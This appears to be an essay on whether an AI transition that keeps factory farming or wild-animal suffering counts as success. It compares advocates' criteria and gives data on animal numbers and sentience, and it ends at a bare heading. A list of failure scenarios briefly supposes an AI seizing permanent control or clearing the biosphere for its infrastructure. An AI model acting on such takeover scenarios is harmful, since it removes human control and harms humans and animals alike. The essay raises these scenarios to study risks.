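# Factory Farming and Wild-Animal Suffering as Tests of Whether the AI Transition Succeeds

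## Farmed animals, wild animals and the standards by which an AI transition is judged

Some decades after AI can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, the world could be one where nobody is poor, people govern themselves and no machine has seized control. Medicine could have ended most of the diseases that used to kill the young. Tens of billions of chickens, pigs and other animals could still live in crowded sheds, much as they did in 2026, and many more could live in fish farms. The transition to advanced AI would then be a success by most accounts of a good transition, which are based on whether humans survive, stay free and flourish. Some animal advocates would call it a failure, or a success only for humans.

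AI companies have usually described their aims in human terms. In *What could AI mean for animals?*, Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy reviewed the published missions and principles of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At the time, all six companies referred to humans in some form and none mentioned animals.

The *AI transition* is the period in which AI matches and then exceeds people at most work, and the state society settles into afterwards. *Advanced AI* is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many writers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and keep "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Harris (2025) prefers "transformative AI" and defines it by its consequences, as AI with such broad skills that using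 it would upend the world's economy, politics and society.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month in *"I was seriously wrong"* that another group, Sentinel, had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

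A *success criterion* is a standard for judging whether a future counts as a good outcome of the transition. A *model benchmark* is a narrower test of how an AI system answers or acts today. Harris suggests that advocates build benchmarks for animal-sympathetic traits in AI models. A chatbot could pass such a test while factory farming continued, since farmers, shoppers and legislators decide how animals are farmed. Cheap cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells without raising and killing an animal) could also end factory farming even if every chatbot still treated animals as commodities.

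Any success criterion also needs a *baseline* to compare the future with. Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, invited readers of an effective altruism forum to vote on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals", and deliberately left "goes well" undefined. Federica Monte, one of those who replied, noted that if it means "better than the status quo", slightly less cramped cages might be enough for a farmed animal. Jim Buhler instead compared the future with a world in which misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) kills or disempowers humanity and probably ends animal farming as a result. Against that baseline, even the complete abolition of farming is only the absence of a harm. The rich, free world with the full sheds therefore passes Monte's version of the test if the sheds are a little roomier, but it fails against Buhler's baseline and falls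 far short of the best that such a wealthy society could have achieved.

How long factory farming lasts matters too. *Lock-in* is a state in which values, laws or practices become very hard to change for a very long time. Elif Özdemir, in the same debate, feared that once AI systems are part of infrastructure and institutions, and perhaps improve themselves, the values built into them will be hard to revise, so that today's disregard for animals outlasts the people who hold it. Harris applies the idea to wild nature as well, where people might lock in present ecosystems and the suffering in them. Bollard is unsure that AGI would lock in anything, good or bad, so long as humans remain in control. If he is right, later generations can still end factory farming, but they may be unable to if Özdemir's fear comes true.

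### The animals alive now

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, the latest year with data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. The great majority were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. The total excludes animals that die before slaughter and, as Our World in Data (2024) points out, the male chicks that the egg industry kills.

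Yearly slaughter figures are a poor guide to how many animals are living on farms at any one time, because one place in a shed holds several broilers (chickens raised for meat) in turn. Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, estimate that about 31 billion farmed land animals are alive at any one time. The chickens in that figure are hard to count. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimates that there are 10.1 billion living broilers, based on yearly slaughter and the age at which American producers kill their birds. A comment under *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, the forum version of the same work, subtracts 8.44 billion laying hens from the FAO's count of 27.2 billion living chickens in 2023 and gets 18.8 billion, nearly twice as many. Brian Tomasik found a similar gap in older data in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild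 animals are there?* and wondered whether meat chickens in developing countries live for several months before slaughter. If they do, many of the extra birds may not live in fast-growth sheds.

Farmed fish, shrimps and insects outnumber the land animals, and the ranges around their numbers are wide.

| Group | Killed in a year | Alive at one time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All farmed land animals | 87.9 billion | about 31 billion | Faunalytics; Anthis and Anthis |
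| Broiler chickens (part of the row above) | 76.2 billion | 10.1 billion | Rethink Priorities |
| Finfish | 134 billion (86–181 billion) | 223 billion (180–265 billion) | Rethink Priorities |
| Shrimps | 440 billion (300–620 billion) | 230 billion (150–370 billion) | Rethink Priorities |
| Black soldier fly larvae and mealworms | 472 billion (51 billion–2.6 trillion) | 38 billion (4–255 billion) | Rethink Priorities |

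More finfish are alive at one time than farms kill in a year, because many take longer than a year to reach harvest and many others die before then. Fishcount estimates that 630 billion crustaceans of all kinds were killed in 2022, with a range of 310 to 950 billion. The insect row is the weakest, because its upper bound for yearly deaths is about fifty times its lower bound and it omits crickets, silkworms and honeybees. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Insect Farming Factsheet* puts the number of farmed insects alive at one time at 142 billion, nearly four times the midpoint in the table. Rethink Priorities expects the number of black soldier fly larvae and mealworms to reach 417 billion by 2033, but its *Investments into insect farming* reports that companies that received 37% of the sector's investment have failed or are struggling.

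*Factory farming* means raising animals, including fish and insects, indoors or in dense confinement at industrial scale. Official definitions are narrower. The US Department of Agriculture requires confinement for at least 45 days a year and a minimum herd or flock size. A chicken farm counts as medium-sized from 37,500 birds. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) notes that the department does not consider how much floor space each bird has. The article also gives the usual global estimates that 74% of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion at any time, live in factory farms, and that the share rises to 94% when farmed fish are included. Both figures come from Anthis and Anthis, who warn that the land estimate relies on an older source with an unclear method. The higher share depends on treating virtually all fish farms as factory farms. It is safe to say that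 most farmed animals live in factory farms, but not to rely on an exact percentage. Neither figure covers farmed insects, which producers typically keep in stacked trays, with billions in a building.

The broiler chicken is the most typical factory-farmed land animal. Breeders have selected it for fast growth, and Our World in Data (2024) reports that after six weeks many of the birds struggle to stand for long and spend most of their time lying down. They live packed together on the floor of a shed, and most are slaughtered within two months of hatching. Farms rely on heavy doses of antibiotics to keep animals alive in these conditions.

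Wild animals far outnumber farmed ones, but nobody has counted them well. Tomasik, who calls his own figures amateur estimates, puts wild birds at 100 to 400 billion and wild mammals at 100 billion to a trillion. His range is 100 billion to 100 trillion each for reptiles and amphibians, and 10 trillion to a quadrillion or more for fish. Such ranges are wide because the underlying surveys vary so much. For reptiles, one survey in an Indian rainforest found about 10,000 per square kilometre of forest floor, and another in Puerto Rico found 3.5 million. Tomasik multiplied densities of that order by the area of the world's tropical forest and got totals that differed by a factor of a hundred. Live Science puts the number of fish at 3.5 trillion, below Tomasik's range. Even with that figure, wild vertebrates outnumber farmed ones by about fifteen to one.

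The evidence on land invertebrates is better. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) gathered some 7,000 measurements from about 500 sites, averaged them for each type of habitat and multiplied each average by the habitat's area. They estimate that the world's soils hold 10¹⁹ arthropods (animals such as insects, spiders and mites), give or take a factor of two. They warn that this range leaves out some biases, since researchers tend to sample in rich countries and in seasons when the animals are plentiful. Mites and springtails make up over 95% of the total, but ground-living ants alone, at about 5 × 10¹⁶, outnumber the farmed shrimps and insects in the table by nearly 200,000 to one.

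Most wild animals die young. In a stable population, each breeding female has on average only two offspring that survive to breed, regardless of how many she produces. Tomasik gives the example of a dust mite that lays 60 to 100 eggs, all but two of which die before breeding. A frog that lays thousands of eggs loses an even larger share. The animals die from hunger, disease, cold and predators, and the suffering these cause among animals outside human care is called *wild-animal suffering*. Some die in the egg, perhaps before they can suffer, so these numbers are a better measure of early death than of pain. People disagree about whether such lives are bad on balance.

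These numbers matter to a success criterion only if the animals are *sentient*, meaning able to feel. Pain is hard to tell from *nociception*, the detection of harmful stimuli, which can trigger a reflex without any feeling. Most scientists accept that all vertebrates can feel pain, according to *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, a paper on Norway lobsters. In April 2024 three philosophers, Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which they developed with 39 scholars, as Andrews recalls in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*. More than 500 people have signed it, according to Scientific American's *The Secret to Understanding Animal Consciousness May Be Joy*. The signatories see strong support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other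 vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs, shrimps and insects, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024). The evidence is indirect. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* describes how insects learn to avoid what has hurt them and change their priorities after a harmful stimulus, which a reflex alone would not produce. A review of over 300 studies persuaded the UK Parliament to recognise octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient in a 2022 act, though scientists still disagree about how to interpret those studies, as *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* acknowledges. A critic writing in The Transmitter called the Declaration a "broad overstatement" that could hurt research. The case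 for sentience is therefore strong for farmed birds and mammals, good for fish, and open for shrimps and insects. Mites and springtails, which make up most of the 10¹⁹, are not on the Declaration's list. How much a sentient animal's welfare counts compared with a human's, its *moral weight*, is a separate question.

### What technical progress has done for animals so far

Many people who doubt that advanced AI will help animals argue from history. Adam Kruger, another participant in Tremlett's debate, at first voted slightly in favour of the statement because he expected AGI to speed up cultivated meat. He changed his mind after reflecting that two centuries of invention had served people very well but had left animals much worse off through factory farming.

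The production figures fit his account. The number of land animals slaughtered for meat has risen for sixty years. Sentient Media's *How many animals are killed for food every day?* reports that the average person ate 2.86 kilograms of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kilograms in 2022, while consumption of most other meats hardly changed. Because chickens are small, the shift towards them increased the number of animals killed per tonne of meat. Fish farming expanded later, and Fishcount estimates that farms killed nine times as many finfish in 2019 as in 1990.

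Bollard's explanation is that the meat industry adopts inventions selectively. It took up antibiotics and mechanised slaughter quickly but has largely shunned immunocastration, which replaces surgical castration with a vaccine, and in ovo sexing, which identifies male chicks before they hatch so that nobody has to kill them afterwards. Antibiotics and mechanised slaughter make meat cheaper, so a farm that refuses them loses customers to its competitors, while a farm that pays for in ovo sexing gains little unless buyers or the law reward it. Early uses of AI show some of the same bias. A Microsoft system helped one shrimp producer raise output per acre by 50%, and Bollard presumes that it did so by crowding the animals more closely.

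This record counts animals but includes little about how they lived, because no regularly updated source tracks conditions on farms. It also leaves out wild animals, and the effects of farming, logging and cities on them are much harder to add up. Part of the growth in slaughter comes from human population growth.

Erich Grunewald, also writing in the debate, accepts that technology has so far been largely good for humans and bad for animals, though he says wild animals complicate the picture a lot. But he thinks human values towards animals improved over the same period, and suggests that pets and working animals are probably treated better now than they once were. On farms, he argues, technology made animal products so much cheaper to produce, and the methods so much crueller, that the harm outweighed the moral gain. He offers no measurements of attitudes, so this is a judgement and not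 a finding. It does explain how concern for animals and the number of animals kept in sheds could rise together, which human indifference alone does not.

The explanation for factory farming also affects what we should expect next. If the cause was indifference, more powerful technology would probably expand it, but if the cause was cost, the outcome depends on which foods technology makes cheap. Grunewald guesses that substitutes for animal meat can still improve much more in taste and price than meat itself can, so acting on kinder values will eventually require less sacrifice. He compares this with the industrial revolution, which in his view probably made many people worse off before it made them better off. In the same debate, Alistair Stewart doubted the usual claim that such progress has been good even for humans, since the move from hunting and gathering to farming brought wealth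 and power at the expense of very many people's welfare. Bollard does not think wealth alone will end factory farming. He writes that the world could already afford to end it many times over and has chosen not to.

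## What animal advocates say success and failure would be

If wealth alone will not end factory farming, animal advocates need to say in advance which futures they would accept. In *What failure looks like for animals* (2025), Alistair Stewart and Niki Dupuis start with the futures they would reject and give four meanings of failure. Animals could suffer more intensely, for longer, in larger numbers, or in ways that are harder to reverse. They could face more exploitation, meaning the use of sentient beings as means without their consent, which Stewart and Dupuis treat as separate from suffering. They could have less scope to flourish, which covers wellbeing, freedom, autonomy and dignity. Or they could go extinct. Stewart and Dupuis count animals only as sentient individuals and set aside the value of species, ecosystems and beautiful landscapes.

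They then sketch ten scenarios, which involve roughly four mechanisms. In two, the harm to animals is a side effect. An AI clears the biosphere to make room for its infrastructure, or building AI speeds up climate change, which drives some species extinct and favours others that produce huge numbers of short-lived young. In two more, permanent control goes to either an AI that regards animals as tools or ornaments, or a small human elite that uses AI to set up a global government and keeps a few animals as pets or in ornamental duck ponds. In four, opposition is lost because advocates become too poor or too repressed to campaign, people become too absorbed in AI-made pleasures to care, the industries that use animals flood the public with convincing propaganda, or new mass ideologies take hold in which animal welfare does not matter. In the remaining two, people have great freedom and use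 it in ways that harm animals. They seed other planets with wild animals to recreate Earth, or they retreat into private domains where nobody can stop a sadistic minority from tormenting animals.

At least half of the ten scenarios, including an AI takeover, a coup and mass poverty, would already count as failures by ordinary human standards. A separate criterion for animals matters most in scenarios where people are content, such as those with absorbing pleasures, propaganda, seeded planets and private domains. None of the ten describes a free and attentive public that keeps farming chickens in sheds, though Stewart and Dupuis do not present the list as complete. Their definitions cover that case mainly because of how long the suffering would last. The sheds would contain no more suffering in any one year than they did in 2026, but it would go on for longer, and it would be harder to reverse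 if laws and habits had entrenched it.

### Two tests of success

In *What success looks like for animals*, the blogger jlmasterson answered Stewart and Dupuis with a list of outcomes to hope for. Success in this account requires powerful AI systems that "structurally reduce suffering and extend moral consideration to animals", but it does not require perfection.

For farmed animals, jlmasterson accepts either a future in which farms continue under massively better conditions or one in which plant-based and cultivated meat replace them. Better conditions would include sensors that detect illness in individual animals, feed that does not make broilers grow until their legs deform, and cameras that catch failed stunning before an animal moves down the slaughter line. Critics fear that farms would use the same equipment to crowd animals more closely, as Bollard presumed of the shrimp producer.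 For wild animals, the list includes drought forecasts that give people time to bring water, cheaper contraceptives for deer in place of culls, and computer models of ecosystems that let people test an intervention before trying it. Americans introduced Asian carp in the 1960s and 1970s to control algae, and the US now spends about $70 million a year trying to control them. People can still do little about predation, parasites and most wild disease.

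Suffering could fall without any growth in moral consideration. One commenter on the post thought this kind of success more likely. In that future, most people stay indifferent to animals, but those who care bargain with those who don't, which philosophers call moral trade. They get most of what they want because the others have to give up little. If both of jlmasterson's conditions are necessary, this would count as failure, even though the chickens might be just as well off. There is still a reason to want wider moral consideration, because a bargain lasts only as long as the people who care have something to offer.

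In March 2026, Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist and strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, offered a more exact test. He says AGI goes well for animals if their ratio of positive to negative experience is above 1 and meaningfully higher than it is today. He counts all sentient nonhuman animals, including any that exist only in computer simulations. His bar for humans is lower, since they need only be as well off as they are now. A future in which nothing changes for either group would therefore count as going well for humans but not for animals. Under these definitions, he gives about a 30% chance that AGI goes well for animals if it goes well for humans.

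Nobody has measured either side of the ratio, and Eckerström Liedholm does not say how to weigh a brief agony against an hour of mild contentment. The result depends heavily on wild animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wild animals have 1,000 units of good experience and 1,000 of bad, and that farmed animals have 1 of good and 9 of bad. The overall ratio is 1,001 to 1,009, or about 0.992. Closing every farm would raise it to exactly 1, a gain of less than 1%, which still fails the test. If the real proportions are anything like these, abolishing factory farming would not be enough to make a future good for animals. Someone who gives insects and other small animals very little moral weight would get a different answer, because the wild total would shrink.

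The ratio also leaves out scale. A thousand planets with Earth's mix of good and bad lives would have the same ratio as Earth but a thousand times the suffering. That would be a catastrophe on a *suffering-focused view*, which puts preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. Eckerström Liedholm points out that the number of animals on Earth cannot fall below zero, while people could seed a very large number of planets with life, so an AI that is indifferent to animals might be especially bad on this view.

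### Serving the wishes of all sentient beings

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret asks whose wishes a superintelligent AI should serve, rather than describing the good future directly. He starts from *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. CEV would replace a fixed list of values for the AI with what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together, so far as those wishes agree. The AI would extrapolate only the wishes of humans alive at the time, so animals would count as much as those humans, on reflection, wanted them to.

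Moret's alternative, *Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, works as follows:

1. The designers decide whose wishes to include, a choice that they cannot leave to the AI. Moret includes every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which takes in almost all animals and possible digital minds.
2. The AI builds a detailed model of each of these minds.
3. The AI improves the models, and leaves the animals themselves alone. The model of a squirrel, for instance, gains knowledge, reasoning ability and time to reflect.
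4. The AI works out what the improved models would agree on and acts accordingly.
5. When new sentient beings come into existence, the AI adds them and works out again what to do.

Moret argues that an AI could extrapolate the wishes of a squirrel, even though squirrels cannot reflect on their values, by starting from the fact that any sentient being at least wants to feel good and not to feel bad. Humans cannot work out what they would want with superhuman knowledge either, so the AI has to supply missing abilities in both cases. He admits that nobody knows what an improved squirrel would want. The simpler the original mind, the more of the result comes from the improvements, and this difference of degree may matter a great deal. A person might recognise her extrapolated wishes as her own, but it is hard to say what would make the wishes of a superhumanly well-informed dust mite the mite's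 own.

Under Moret's rule about new beings, those who already exist determine which new ones the AI creates. The rule is meant to stop the AI from creating vast numbers of digital minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy and then ignoring everyone else, which it could do if it served everyone who would exist after its action. If people seeded a planet with animals anyway, those animals would count as soon as they existed, and Moret expects that the AI would then almost certainly prevent their suffering.

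Moret compares the human-only version with one that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive of the first lab to build such an AI. Men might well want, on reflection, to treat women as equals, but few people would consider that possibility enough protection for women. He thinks animals have more to fear than the excluded humans would, because people care less about animals than about each other and have already built factory farms. Yudkowsky has objected that many people do not want animals included, and that programmers who included them anyway would be favouring the preferences of people who care about animals. Moret answers that Yudkowsky would include young children and people who have never heard of AI, even though they have no more power over the decision than animals do.

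The sheer number of small animals is the harder problem. Eckerström Liedholm worries about a "tyranny of the tiny", in which an AI gives so much weight to copepods, tiny and numerous marine crustaceans, that human extinction looks like minor collateral damage. When a reader raised a similar worry about ants and dust mites, Moret replied that the AI would follow what the ants would want after reflection, made as coherent as possible with everyone else's wishes, and not what they want now. This deals with the crudest form of the worry. But elsewhere Moret answers the objection that predators might want to go on hunting by appealing to the astronomical number of victims whose wishes would count against any vast spread of suffering. If numbers count against the predators, it is hard to deny that they also count in favour of the mites.

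Moret is unsure that anyone should try to implement the proposal. An AI that valued digital minds but misread their suffering might create enormous numbers of miserable ones, which an AI that ignored digital minds would be less likely to do. A campaign to include animals could also provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off. These are serious reasons not to build such an AI, but we can still use the idea as a success criterion and judge a future by whether it resembles what all sentient beings would want on reflection. A future that still has sheds full of broilers that struggle to stand would almost certainly not meet that criterion.

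### Societies that can still change course

Other proposals concern how a society makes decisions more than how its animals live. Max Taylor, in *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI* (2023), wants governments to name animals in their commitments on AI, protect them in binding law and give them representatives on the bodies that oversee AI. Parts of this have precedents. Germany has created an office for animal welfare, with a permanent post for representing animals' interests, and a British law requires policymakers, at least in principle, to consider those interests when making or changing laws. Both countries still have factory farms, so a society could take such steps without ending factory farming. Wider public consultation might not help either, because the people consulted may not think animals matter. Taylor adds that consulting vegans would be a start but not enough, since this would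 capture only the benefit that humans get from seeing animals treated well.

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) sets a standard for society as a whole and does not mention animals. He calls a society a *viatopia* if it is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. A viatopia might take the form of a *long reflection*, an earlier idea that he and Toby Ord promoted, in which people spend a stable period, safe from calamity, debating what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. This period might not last many years if AI does much of the thinking. A viatopia would probably have material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep a wide variety of futures possible and help better arguments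 win over time.

Under MacAskill's exact definition, a society that can correct itself is a viatopia only if it is also likely enough to use its freedom well. Its expected value must be at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

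A society with factory farms could meet MacAskill's definition. If a best feasible future is worth 1 and contains no factory farming, a society with an 80% chance of reaching one and a 20% chance of getting stuck in a future worth 0 has an expected value of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5. But permanent factory farming on a vast scale may have a value well below 0. If the bad future is worth −5, the same odds give an expected value of 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, and the society fails. MacAskill leaves those values open, so two people could accept his definition but disagree about whether a society meets it because one of them gives chickens more moral weight.

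The animals that die while people deliberate count too, because MacAskill defines an outcome as the whole history of a society. At the 2024 rate, people would slaughter about 4.4 trillion land animals during fifty years of deliberation. A consequentialist might regard even that as a small loss compared with a future of millions of years, but someone who thinks that a bad enough process spoils its result would disagree. MacAskill allows for such views, and gives the example of a dictator who seizes power and then imposes his benevolent will.

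Viatopia also depends on people reflecting well. In a reply to MacAskill, Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, doubted that the vast majority can reflect on their values in a positive way, and added that morality is in large part a contest for status. Animals also cannot argue their own case. A society could keep the question of farming open and debate it well for centuries without ever closing a farm. MacAskill does not assume that a rich society will reach the right answer. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even abundant futures risk moral catastrophe, because the best futures are a narrow target.

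### Slightly larger cages

Suppose that after the AI transition every farmed animal has slightly more room, but breeds, lifespans, slaughter and numbers stay the same. Whether this counts as success depends on the standard used, and often on the baseline that standard compares against.

| Standard | Baseline | Verdict on slightly larger cages |
|---|---|---|
| "Better than the status quo" (Monte) | Today's world | Pass |
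| Four meanings of failure (Stewart and Dupuis) | Today's world | Not a failure, unless farming lasts longer or becomes harder to end |
| Less suffering and more moral consideration (jlmasterson) | Today's world, with a large improvement | Fail |
| Ratio of good to bad experience (Eckerström Liedholm) | Today's ratio, and a ratio of 1 | Fail |
| What all sentient beings would want (Moret) | Close to the best achievable | Fail |
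| Representation in law and government (Taylor) | None | Depends on who spoke for the animals |
| Viatopia (MacAskill) | The best feasible outcome | Depends on the chance of further change |
| Misaligned AI has ended farming (Buhler) | A world with no farms | Fail |

The reform fails Eckerström Liedholm's test even if we leave out wild animals. With the invented figures used earlier, larger cages might change the farmed animals' good and bad experience from 1 and 9 to 1.5 and 8.5. The ratio of good to bad would rise by more than half but stay far below 1. Across all animals, the ratio would rise by about a tenth of a percent.

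I assumed that the number of animals stays the same, but it may not. If the number of land animals slaughtered kept growing at its 2024 rate, it would double in about 38 years. The average bird would then be slightly better off than today, but total suffering would probably be much greater. The reform would be progress for each animal and still be part of a failure in Stewart and Dupuis's first sense.

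In Tremlett's debate, Tristan Katz compared each future with what would have happened without AI, rather than with today's world. By that standard, an AI that fixes current values in place is very bad if people were gradually coming to care more about animals, but not so bad if the movement to help wild animals was going to fail. By the same reasoning, slightly larger cages are a loss if people would otherwise have abolished cages by 2060, and a gain if they would have kept the old ones.

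For viatopia, the effect of larger cages on later reform matters most. Larger cages might get people used to the idea that hens have interests. They might also reassure shoppers enough to end the debate over how hens are treated. In Tremlett's debate, Monte warned that minor improvements made with AI could hide systemic cruelty from the public. Knowing that cages have become larger is not enough to tell which effect is more likely.

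Stewart's personal standard is stricter than the list he wrote with Dupuis. He generally rejects adding up welfare across individuals, and he wrote in Tremlett's debate that even an "AGI Omelas" would not be a case of AGI going well. Omelas is Ursula Le Guin's fictional city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. On his view, higher average welfare does not make up for the animals that still suffer badly.

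### Where the standards conflict

Some of the disagreement would remain even if farms gave animals plenty of space, AI caught every illness early and slaughter were painless. jlmasterson would accept this as one of the two good futures for farmed animals, and it would raise Eckerström Liedholm's ratio. Anyone who thinks exploitation is wrong in itself would still object, and would object more if the popularity of such farms doubled the number of animals kept.

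The sharpest disagreement is over whether the extinction of wild animals would be a failure. Stewart and Dupuis say it would, and put an AI that wipes out the biosphere first on their list. A commenter replied that because so many wild animals die young, their lives may well contain more suffering than happiness, so this scenario might be better than the present. One of the two authors expressed some sympathy with that view but said the list had to accommodate people who think the extinction of wild species would be very bad.

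That accommodation fits awkwardly with their premise that only sentient individuals count. If a species has no value of its own, extinction can be bad only because of what happens to the animals that die or because it prevents good lives. The second reason has little force for someone who thinks most wild lives are bad. Other advocates disagree with each other too. One participant in the *AGI and animals discussion thread* counted the loss of wild habitat to economic growth as a benefit because it reduces wild-animal suffering. jlmasterson counts AI that protects endangered species from poachers as a success.

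Eckerström Liedholm's test is undefined if all animals disappear, because the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. If wild animals died out but factory farms remained, the ratio would cover only farmed animals, and the future would fail the test badly. He thinks it somewhat more likely than not that wild animals' experiences are negative on balance, but he is very uncertain. For someone who weighs good and bad experience equally and has no idea which predominates, a change in the number of wild animals is neither good nor bad in expectation. It is then extremely valuable to find out which predominates and to avoid locking in a decision before doing so.

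MacAskill's emphasis on keeping options open supports the same caution. A later society could still reduce wild animal populations if it concluded that the animals' lives were bad, but it might be unable to restore populations that an earlier society had destroyed. But if wild animals' lives are mostly bad, every year of delay adds an enormous number of bad lives.

Under Moret's proposal, whether the disappearance of wild animals counts as a failure may depend on how it happens. Animals alive now would presumably not want an AI to kill them, even after reflection, so clearing the biosphere that way would fail. But the proposal gives animals no say until they exist. If living animals would on reflection prefer fewer births, it might allow the contraceptives that jlmasterson suggests for deer, which could shrink a population and eventually end it without killing any animal. Stewart and Dupuis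 would have to call the loss of a species a failure, even if it reduced suffering.

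## The view that carrying factory farming forward would make the transition a failure

Animal advocates disagree about wild animals and about painless farms, but most would probably be quick to reject a future in which people come through the AI transition rich, free and in control, and then keep tens of billions of chickens in crowded sheds for as long as civilisation lasts. The fiercest case against that future is *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* (June 2026), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He thinks factory farming is already much worse than anything people do to each other, and that it would be worse still if it lasted and spread to other planets for no benefit. That would mean, in his view, that "the fight for good was lost" in some deep sense.

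Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, is calmer. He counts the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry among the injustices that must end, and adds that people can end them if humanity survives. For Ord, survival gives people the chance to put things right. Holders of the stricter view add that people who survive and never take that chance have failed. Their argument runs as follows:

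1. The suffering of farmed animals matters morally.
2. That suffering is vast, and people could avoid it.
3. Advanced AI will remove the excuse that people are too poor, or too short of alternatives, to stop.
4. If factory farming survives the transition, lock-in will make it last.
5. A transition that makes a vast, avoidable wrong permanent has failed.

On this view, the transition fails if factory farming survives it. Someone can accept this and still expect factory farming to end. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, puts the chance of eventual abolition at perhaps 60%.

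### What the critics deny

Few people say outright that the suffering of farmed animals does not matter. More say that it matters much less than human suffering. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) cites several philosophers in support of the claim that humans have a significantly higher capacity for wellbeing than individuals of most other species. This claim is compatible with the first premise. To avoid the argument's conclusion, a critic has to give each animal's suffering so little weight that even the suffering of tens of billions of them matters little.

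Other critics doubt that people could avoid the suffering without unacceptable losses. The philosopher Williams (2015) writes in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that if Americans gave up animal farming, half a million meat-processing workers would have to retrain, farmers would have to plant vegetables instead of feed crops, and restaurants would need new menus. He concludes that only a society able to absorb short-term losses could make the change. Advanced AI would presumably create such a society, which is why the argument needs its claim about scarcity.

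Some people dispute that claim because they think scarcity was never the reason for factory farming. Bollard's view that the world could already afford to end it implies that scarcity is no longer an excuse. In the discussion of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, one participant noted that people could save a great deal of energy today by eating soybeans directly, yet they still raise animals. What counts as a good use of energy depends on what people want, and many want meat. This is a good reason to doubt that abundance alone will end factory farming. It doesn't undermine the premise that people would have less to say in their own defence than they do now if they kept factory farms when an alternative cost them nothing.

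The claim about lock-in has the most critics. Bollard doubts that advanced AI would lock anything in while humans stay in control. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that a civilisation able to build self-replicating space probes could easily grow meat more cheaply than it could raise animals. According to *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, Bollard responds to that kind of optimism by arguing that cultural and political barriers would remain even if AI invented excellent substitutes, and that farmers might use better technology to farm more intensively. Critics who expect factory farming to end don't dispute that a future that kept it would be a failure.

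### Mistakes that a whole society can miss

Most people do not regard chicken sheds as an atrocity, but Williams argues that this is weak evidence that the sheds are not one. He defines a *moral catastrophe* as serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that is large in scale and the responsibility of many members of society. Nearly every past society committed wrongs of this kind, often while thinking well of itself. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they owned slaves and crucified people. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to have no such blind spot.

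Williams's other reason is arithmetical. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as the world's response to poverty or the scale of imprisonment in America, is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. A person can therefore be confident about each practice and still think it more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe.

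If the premises about suffering hold, factory farming meets all three of Williams's conditions, since nearly everyone who buys meat shares the responsibility. But other practices could meet them too, and Williams's own candidates include abortion, divorce and the pressure on women to continue accidental pregnancies. In a post that borrows Williams's title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Bentham's Bulldog adds falling birth rates and the possibility that secularism sends people to hell, though he does not believe in every item on his list. He then tries to narrow the list by arguing that most past atrocities came from a moral circle that was too small, so the most likely victims today are sentient beings whom most people leave out of it.

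This is plausible, but it depends on who is judging the past. Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, observes that many people in 500 CE would have been unhappy with modern Western tolerance of homosexuality and gluttony. They would have seen decline where Bentham's Bulldog sees progress. Williams says he is writing for moral realists, who think there are moral facts that a whole society can get wrong. For anyone else, the historical record shows that values change, but not whether they improve.

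Williams's argument is more useful on lock-in. Someone who is 95% sure that factory farming is acceptable still has a reason not to make it permanent, because there is a 5% chance that it is a very large wrong. Williams recommends a society that can change quickly, with money saved for moral emergencies and laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. He also argues that even if activists won all their causes, some other catastrophe would probably still be under way. If any ongoing catastrophe made a transition a failure, almost every transition would fail, including one that closed every factory farm. The argument against factory farming avoids this problem because it applies only to transitions that make the wrong permanent.

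### Suffering, rights and what farms reveal

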